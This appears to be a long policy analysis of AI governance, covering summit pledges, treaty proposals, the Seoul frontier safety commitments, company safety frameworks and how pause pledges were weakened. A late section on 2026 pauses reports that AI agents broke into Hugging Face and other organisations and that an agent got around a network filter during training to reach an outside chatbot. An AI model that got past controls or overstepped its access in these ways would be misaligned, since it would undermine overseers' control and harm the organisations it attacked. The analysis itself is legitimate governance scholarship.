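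Developers also act on what they believe the payoffs are. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", and anyone who believes that won't expect a reckless release to hurt the country that makes it. Good evidence could change such beliefs. If shared tests persuaded both developers in the first case that releasing alone was worth 2.5, not 4, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. A scientific report or a network of testers could therefore make a voluntary pledge workable without an added penalty, if governments and companies believed the results.

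### What they want instead

Most people who accept the structural objection want an agreement that makes cheating easier to detect or more expensive. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify how well each country regulates AI. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A government that rejected the standards would lose trade, so it would have a reason to join even if it did not care about safety.

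In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport propose that national regulators license the development of powerful models and that governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years while they build international institutions. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban with no fixed length.

A more detailed proposal comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if developers build it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They would also track AI chips and restrict research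 that could lead to superintelligence.

This would be a drastic limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also acknowledge that better training methods could weaken the agreement. If a developer can build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, inspectors have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

Yonadav Shavit suggests how inspectors might do this work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors could then check whether the recorded training would have produced the saved copies. They would also have to track chips from the factory, because a developer could otherwise train a model on undeclared chips.

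Some executives want less than this. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and a way to report serious incidents internationally. In the same week, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported them. American opposition is therefore at least as great an obstacle to a treaty as to the summits.

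### How well treaties work

Treaties often disappoint too. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research on the effects of treaties. According to Steven Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured these effects statistically, then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

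Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the design feature that seemed most likely to help. Poirier and Hoffman's later brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommends that governments use it more.

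The finding covers only the treaties that researchers had studied, out of more than 250,000, and an average does not show that any particular treaty failed. Governments also choose which treaties to join. Some join because they already comply, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is, while others join because they have a serious problem, which can make it look less effective. Still, the synthesis is strong evidence against assuming that a promise will work just because it is legally binding.

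The success of trade agreements fits the two-developer example. When one country raises a tariff illegally, another country loses money, notices and can retaliate. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, where every country has an interest in all the others complying, so independent inspection matters more. An AI threshold resembles disarmament in this respect. Trager and colleagues try to make the threshold work more like a trade agreement. Given Hoffman's results, their idea looks better than a treaty that simply tells governments to be careful.

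Voluntary agreements can fail in the same way. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers asked well-placed people in four high-income countries about a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Most said the code had not significantly changed policy, and the answers were much the same after four years as after eleven months. The study is small and relies on people's impressions, but it gives little support to the hope that voluntary agreements become effective with time alone.

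Treaties are also slow to take effect. The 2012 tobacco protocol came into force only in 2018, and a similar delay for AI could make technical limits obsolete before they applied. Governments can withdraw too, as the United States did in 2019 when it left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

Defenders of the summits add that a treaty needs a forum to start in. Officials have to learn what other governments will accept, which is easier before anyone has asked them to sign something binding. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports that Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, said in Paris she was confident the right conversations were happening because the right people had come, even if the official results showed no tangible progress.

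The best precedent is probably the agreements to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But the Vienna Convention was itself a treaty that provided for a secretariat and regular meetings, and the American government was among those pressing for strong controls. Governments could give the AI summits a secretariat without American help, but they would find it harder to make up for American opposition.

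## Did companies do what they pledged in Seoul?

No treaty limits how companies build frontier AI, so its safety depends partly on their promises. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the most detailed promises companies have made at an AI summit, and some are specific enough for outsiders to check. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published a safety framework by December 2025. Reviewers have judged most of the frameworks they graded to be mediocre or worse, and it is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework.

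### What the companies promised

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined them. The Paris summit opened three days later, so these four had little time to meet the deadline.

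The companies' main promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit to show how they were keeping the commitments. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs explaining what the companies would do.

In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what the model can do, how people might use or misuse it, and how well its safeguards work.

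In Paragraph II, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close its models were to crossing them. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that says only that it will not accept unreasonable risk does not meet this standard. A threshold is more likely to meet it if it names a weapon, a type of user and a way to measure how much the model helps that user.

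In paragraph III, the companies promised to explain how they would keep risks within the thresholds. For example, they might change how a model behaves or protect its weights, the numbers a developer adjusts during training. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

Paragraph IV contains the pause pledge. The companies agreed to describe what they would do if a model crossed a risk threshold, and to develop or deploy it further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce the risk enough. Several companies have since weakened their versions of this promise.

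In the other four paragraphs, the companies promised to keep improving their methods (V) and to give people the responsibility and resources to carry them out (VI). They also promised to tell the public how they were doing this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit would justify (VII), and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risk (VIII).

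The companies also affirmed eight existing practices, including testing models by trying to make them misbehave, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting what models can and cannot do. The list repeats, in the same order, the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

The British government's announcement emphasised that leading companies, "including from China and the UAE", had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. But the commitments leave the companies considerable discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and each company judges for itself whether a risk is below its threshold. The companies also said that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly, so a company that rewrites its framework does not necessarily break its promise.

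### Who published a framework

The first scorecard came from the Midas Project, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. It announced on 19 February 2025 that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments (Midas Project, 2025). It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

The Midas Project judged the content of companies' policies, so a company could fail even if it had published a framework. Meta, which had published one before the summit, was among the ten that failed. The group found vague and incomplete thresholds even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, but it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The Midas Project exists to press companies on such promises, so a strict reading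 of the commitments suits its purpose, and a more lenient reader could have counted fewer failures.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, lists the companies that have published a safety framework. It does not grade them and says that a listing is not an endorsement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

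A companion page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to METR, one of the remaining two, IBM, had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and the other, Samsung, had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that Britain had celebrated in May 2024, and the Technology Innovation Institute, one of the two signatories from the UAE, had therefore still not published a framework 19 months later.

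METR has a stake in safety frameworks, since it helped Anthropic develop the first one in 2023 and offers to help other companies write theirs. That might affect its view of how useful they are, but it has little effect on a list of which companies have published one.

The list seems to have stopped growing soon after the Paris summit. METR (2025) already linked to Nvidia's framework in the March edition of its report, so the total had probably reached twelve within weeks of the deadline. None of the other eight companies published a framework during the rest of the year.

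METR's figures imply a compliance rate of 12 of 20 for all signatories, or 60%, and ten of 16 for the original group, or about 63%. Some accounts, including Longterm Wiki, instead give "12 of 16", or 75%, which wrongly counts Magic and Nvidia among the original 16. Longterm Wiki also misdates the figure to December 2024, since several of the companies published their frameworks only in February 2025.

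*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework. It also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, which brings the total to eight of 20 signatories. China already requires companies to register public generative AI services and pass a security assessment before release, so a Chinese developer may see less need for its own framework. But the paper's review found that these rules mostly target content and security, and do much less about catastrophic risk.

 

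Some of the eight may no longer build frontier models. The commitments cover only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess. But all the signatories promised to publish a framework, with no exception for companies in this position.

### How good the frameworks are, and who follows them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers only seven of the 20 signatories, but it has newer evidence on them and grades what they have done. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, then graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

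| Company | Status of the Seoul framework | Did the company answer the survey? | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, mostly in operation | Yes; the institute attributes the status to its answer | B- |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | Yes | C |
| Meta | Published, mostly in operation | Yes; the wording matches Anthropic's | C- |
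| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | No | D |
| Z.ai | Not published | Yes | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not published | No | F |

Anthropic's status comes from its own description of its progress, and Meta's probably does too. Companies have a reason to describe their own progress generously. xAI did not return the survey, so its status must be based on other evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, wants a ban on superintelligence, and the index also tracks whether companies endorsed the institute's statement calling for one. Those endorsements do not directly affect the grades for safety frameworks, but a panel chosen by the institute may expect more than the companies promised in Seoul. In an earlier edition, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute also warned that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance practices that are less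 common in China. This is a fair warning about the overall grades, but it does not excuse Z.ai for failing to publish a document it had promised.

The reviewers' specific complaints are more informative than the letter grades. They thought that Anthropic should replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI should stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers. They found no procedure at xAI for basing release decisions on whether a model had crossed a threshold. A framework with that gap may satisfy the promise to publish while doing nothing to stop the release of a dangerous model.

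Companies have also qualified their promises. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commercial condition could rule out almost any expensive safeguard.

A weak framework is easier to follow than a strong one. Meta's framework, which got a C-, is supposedly mostly in operation, while OpenAI is still implementing its framework, which got a C+. Progress on implementation is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a framework offers.

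Anthropic visibly acted on its framework when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had set a threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it could not clearly rule out that the new model had reached it. As a precaution, it strengthened the security of the model's weights and made the model's safeguards harder to get around, according to Zhang and colleagues. This is how a framework should work, with a test result leading to measures the company had chosen beforehand. But Anthropic ran the process itself, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell if a company failed to act when it should have.

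Compliance is even harder to check when companies change their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone who wants to check a decision first has to find out which version applied. The evidence may improve, because California has required large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

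### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat competing models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made in Seoul and at the White House.

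Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, and one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A fuller report appears to have followed in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories came from more than ten parties and included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK is a campaign group, and its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. The letter now has 63 parliamentary signatures.

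The parliamentarians relied mainly on paragraph VIII, which covers the role of outsiders. They said that Google's first model card lacked any real detail about external tests, and that the company had refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. They also objected to Google labelling the model "experimental", because anyone on the internet could use it. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public has access, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

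Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

The Seoul commitments support the complaint about lateness less than they first appear to. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, but they did not define "deployment" or set a deadline for publishing each assessment's results. The White House commitments support the complaint better, because Google agreed in 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

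The parliamentarians had a stronger case about outside testing. A company that has promised to explain how governments are involved, "if at all", should be able to say whether a government institute tested its flagship model. Google did so in its August statement, five months after the release. But it did not say there when the institute had tested the model, and a test after release cannot affect the decision to release it. Google could reply that paragraph VIII requires only a general explanation of its process, not a list of testers for each model. The wording allows that reading, but it makes the promise nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about a particular model.

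Other companies have also tested the limits of their promises. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That argument was reasonable under the Seoul definition, since OpenAI's own reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But if companies can decide for themselves which models are at the frontier, they can choose which models their promises cover.

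### Google's record, paragraph by paragraph

The Gemini dispute concerns only part of what Google promised. The table compares Google's wider record with each commitment, though the judgements in the last column are necessarily rough.

| Commitment | What Google has done | Has it kept the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before Paris | Published its Frontier Safety Framework | Yes |
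| I. Assess risks | Says that it and outsiders test its models as part of development | Probably, but the timing of outside tests is unclear |
| II. Set thresholds | Defined "critical capability levels" | Partly; the Future of Life Institute wants them to be measurable |
| III. Explain safeguards | Described safeguards, but said in 2025 that adopting them might depend on what other developers did | Partly |
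| IV. Act when a model crosses a threshold | Set out a process, but weakened its pause pledge | Doubtful |
| V. Keep improving | Added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company to its framework | Yes |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Left it unclear who can stop a release independently of senior executives | Doubtful |
| VII. Be transparent | Published its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but promised to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level | Partly |
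| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Confirmed British testing of Gemini 2.5 five months after the release | Late and without dates |

Google has done best at writing and extending its framework. Its record is weakest on paragraphs IV and VI, which matter most if a model turns out to be dangerous, because someone must then be able to delay a valuable product. The parliamentarians did not accuse Google of releasing a model above its own thresholds without safeguards. If Google has not yet had to decide whether to delay such a model, its record so far gives little evidence of what it would do.

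### How companies kept their White House promises

The 2023 White House commitments are a useful comparison because researchers have examined them more systematically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 specific promises and searched the public documents of each of the 16 companies that signed for evidence that it had kept them. A company got one point for each promise with enough evidence and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

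The average score was 54% according to the published paper's abstract, or 53.3% according to its results section. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13.3%.

These results also bear on Seoul, where companies reaffirmed the same eight practices. Ten of the companies in the study also signed the Seoul commitments. Of these, the eight that have published a safety framework average about 68%, while the two that have not, IBM and Inflection AI, average 45%. The group is too small to prove much, but companies that did more to document one set of promises also tended to do more to document the other.

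Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This is worrying because a thief could misuse the weights. The researchers looked for evidence of security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9% elsewhere in the paper, but the individual scores they report average 17%.)

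A company with a low score could still have good security that it keeps quiet about, because the researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024. Companies may have reason to keep quiet, since describing defences in detail may help attackers. But at least one company published evidence on each of the three points, so secrecy cannot fully explain why eleven published nothing that counted.

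Some scores were also too high. Companies with no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because the promise did not apply to them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. When a promise was too vague for the researchers to tell what would count as keeping it, they decided to give credit for any constructive step.

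Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be more precise, suit the kind of company making them, and be open to public checks. They suggest that each company publish a report about six months after signing that describes what it has done about each commitment. The report could also separate what the company changed because of its promise from what it would have done anyway. The Seoul companies set a deadline for their frameworks but not for such a report.

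## Did the summits cause the change, and did it last?

Three of the twelve companies with a safety framework had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit cannot have caused those three frameworks. Most of the other nine published theirs shortly before the Paris deadline, which suggests the promise at least affected their timing. But by the summer of 2026, four of the leading developers had weakened the most demanding part of their frameworks, the pause pledge.

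### When the frameworks appeared

Most of the dates below come from METR's list, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Where the copy lacks a date, the order of METR's list, the companies' file names and the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) help narrow it down.

| Company | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley |
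| OpenAI | December 2023, as a beta version | The month after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Shortly before Seoul |
| Magic | 2024, probably after May | Between Seoul and Paris |
| Naver | 2024, probably after May | Between Seoul and Paris |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before Paris |
| G42 | By 8 February 2025 | Days before Paris |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Probably days before Paris |
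| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Two days before Paris |
| Amazon | About 8 February 2025 | Days before Paris |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Around the time of Paris |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Around or after Paris |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | Missed the deadline |

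The date for xAI is uncertain because METR includes the company in a list posted on 8 February, but the draft METR links to has 20 February in its file name.

If Cohere met the deadline, seven companies published a first framework in the 264 days between the two summits. At least four of them published in the final week, compared with an expected average of about 0.2 if all seven had picked dates at random. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, also issued a second version that February. This cluster is hard to explain without the deadline.

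The deadline got companies to publish frameworks more reliably than it got them to include the pause conditions they had promised. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers halting both development and deployment. In March 2025, METR checked all twelve frameworks for conditions under which the company would halt either one. The three companies that published before Seoul had included conditions for both, but of the nine that published later, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft had.

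The dates also can't show that any model became safer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company's documented commitments may not reflect what it does. They assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Evidence of greater safety would have to come from the models or from decisions about them, such as a company delaying a release because of a test result.

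An earlier pledge suggests that a deadline and a public document mattered. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. People could not check on a company's website whether it had kept that promise, but they could easily see if a framework was missing.

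### Other reasons to publish

METR, not a summit, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and it worked with Anthropic on the first one. To prepare for the Bletchley summit, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a guide called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites along with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's framework appeared the month after Bletchley, before the Seoul summit. If the British requests influenced it, the summit series deserves some credit for it.

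Imitation explains much of what the later frameworks contain. In August 2024, METR described the elements common to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and in March 2025 it found largely the same elements at nine more companies. The Seoul commitments similarly combine tests, thresholds, safeguards and a halt, so the companies that wrote the first frameworks probably influenced the summit at least as much as the summit influenced them. But imitation alone doesn't explain why so many companies published in the same week.

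Some companies may have written their frameworks partly for customers. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its framework concentrates on risks to those businesses, such as insecure code and outputs that break discrimination law. The framework looks more like reassurance for buyers than a plan to prevent catastrophe. A company can satisfy its customers and fulfill a summit pledge with the same document, so the two motives are hard to separate.

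Companies also had reason to expect legislation. The European Union had already passed its AI Act by the time of the Paris summit, and experts were drafting the code that would explain how to comply with it. A company that expected to need a framework for European regulators lost little by publishing one early. Expected regulation is the strongest alternative to the summit as an explanation for why companies published frameworks at all. It explains the timing less well, since none of the relevant legal duties began in February 2025.

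Most likely, METR and Anthropic supplied the template, the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to copy it, and the Seoul promise set the deadline. The promise may have done more than that for a few companies. Without it, xAI might have published its draft much later or not at all, but no public evidence settles this.

### Four weakened pledges

Companies risk little by promising to publish a document, but a promise to stop work on a model could lose them their position in the market. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers wrote that this encouraged "a collective race to the bottom".

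The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That might affect how harshly they judge the changes. It is easier to check whether the wording changed, because the companies publish their frameworks.

Under its first framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk after adding safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, it adopted a new framework that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers have released. It may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI still promises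 safeguards during development for models that reach its highest risk level, "critical", so it has qualified its pledge more than dropped it.

In February 2025 Meta said it would stop developing any model that reached Meta's critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The institute's reviewers say that Meta has since backtracked, and that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. They give less detail about these two companies.

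Counting the frameworks that mention a halt does not show whether their commitments have weakened. By METR's count, frameworks with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine between March and December 2025, and those with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. OpenAI rewrote its rule during this period. Stelling and colleagues read the texts more closely and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors.

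One reasonable argument for doing so is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control, since a second system that escapes its developer is a second problem regardless of what the first is doing. If each company may match the next one's safeguards, standards can also fall until the least careful company sets them for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than others slows that decline but does not stop it.

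### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The clearest case is Anthropic, which had published the first framework and made the best-known pause pledge. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly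 that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now offers only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. The reorganised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry in its first section and "Commitments Related to Competitors" in an appendix. The institute found that Anthropic's promises for itself are less ambitious than its recommendations for the industry.

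The new policy also adds risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models, and it sets rules for outside experts to review them. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Regular explanations give outsiders more to examine than a promise to stop at some future point does, but Anthropic can publish a report whether it decides to go ahead or wait.

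Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also said it had hoped the industry would reach agreement about risks, but this had not happened. It told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

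Anthropic is describing the two-developer problem here, and its argument has some merit. If it had stopped for a year, its competitors would have carried on, and it would have had less money for safety research and less influence on regulation. But Anthropic could have expected this competition when it made the pledge in 2023, because OpenAI and Google were already level with it or ahead. A pause pledge is most useful when stopping would hurt the company that made it. If the pledge applies only when competitors also stop, it gives the public little protection in a race.

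Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic deserved blame. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable. But he appreciated its honesty, and thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later or change the policy just before a release. METR's policy director was more worried about the loss of clear thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that he feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping.

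OpenAI had tied its safeguards to competitors ten months before Anthropic's retreat. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers therefore gave Anthropic too much of the responsibility by saying that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's decision probably mattered more as a signal. If the company most closely identified with the pause pledge thinks it can't keep one, its competitors are unlikely to feel ashamed of weakening theirs.

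### Did this break the Seoul commitments?

Read plainly, the Seoul text conflicts with clauses that depend on what competitors do. The pause pledge, as AGORA reproduces it, contains no exception for a company whose competitor is less careful. Paragraph IV also requires "explicit processes" for a model that crosses a threshold, and a promise to consider pausing hardly meets that requirement.

A company has two possible answers. First, the signatories said that their approaches to all eight paragraphs might evolve if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. Second, the signatories agreed that thresholds could reflect "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", so a company could set its threshold by the harm its model adds to what other models already make possible. If a competitor then released a dangerous model, the threshold would rise, and the company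 could go ahead without crossing it.

Those answers make it hard to say that the companies broke the Seoul commitments by rewriting their frameworks. A company would directly contradict paragraph IV if it kept its threshold, found that a model had crossed it, and released the model anyway because a competitor had done so. But if a company can always move the threshold first, and nobody has the authority to object, the pause pledge restrains it only as long as it wants to be restrained. The companies probably complied with the wording of the Seoul commitments but gave up much of their purpose.

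### What made companies stop in 2026

Some companies halted work in 2026, but no summit prompted any of the main stoppages. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

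In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, but in both accounts OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong.

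The frameworks seem to have played some part. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the critical level for cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is roughly what its framework requires. But the announcement came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold or the attack mattered more.

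These pauses also weaken the claim that no company can realistically stop alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both did so without waiting for an agreement. But they stopped only some kinds of work, and only for weeks, which is a much easier test than a year-long pause would be.

Government orders can work faster than either. Within days of Anthropic releasing a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the model suspended, citing national security, the Future of Life Institute reports. The administration rejects global governance of AI, but it was willing to stop an American company from offering a model, and it could do so under American law without a summit.

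### How the pledges became law

Lawmakers have meanwhile turned much of what the companies promised in Seoul into legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show compliance another way. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act that December. Zhang and colleagues describe the two laws as nearly identical.

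| Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Set thresholds and assess whether a model has crossed them | Set measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds | Describe in detail how the company tests for dangerous capabilities |
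| Explain safeguards | Apply safeguards throughout a model's life | Describe how the company applies safeguards | Describe the company's safeguards |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk stays above the threshold | Keep the most serious risks acceptable | No general duty to pause, but the company must follow its own framework | No general duty to pause, but the company must follow its own framework |
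| No penalty | The AI Act's duties are binding | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeated violations |

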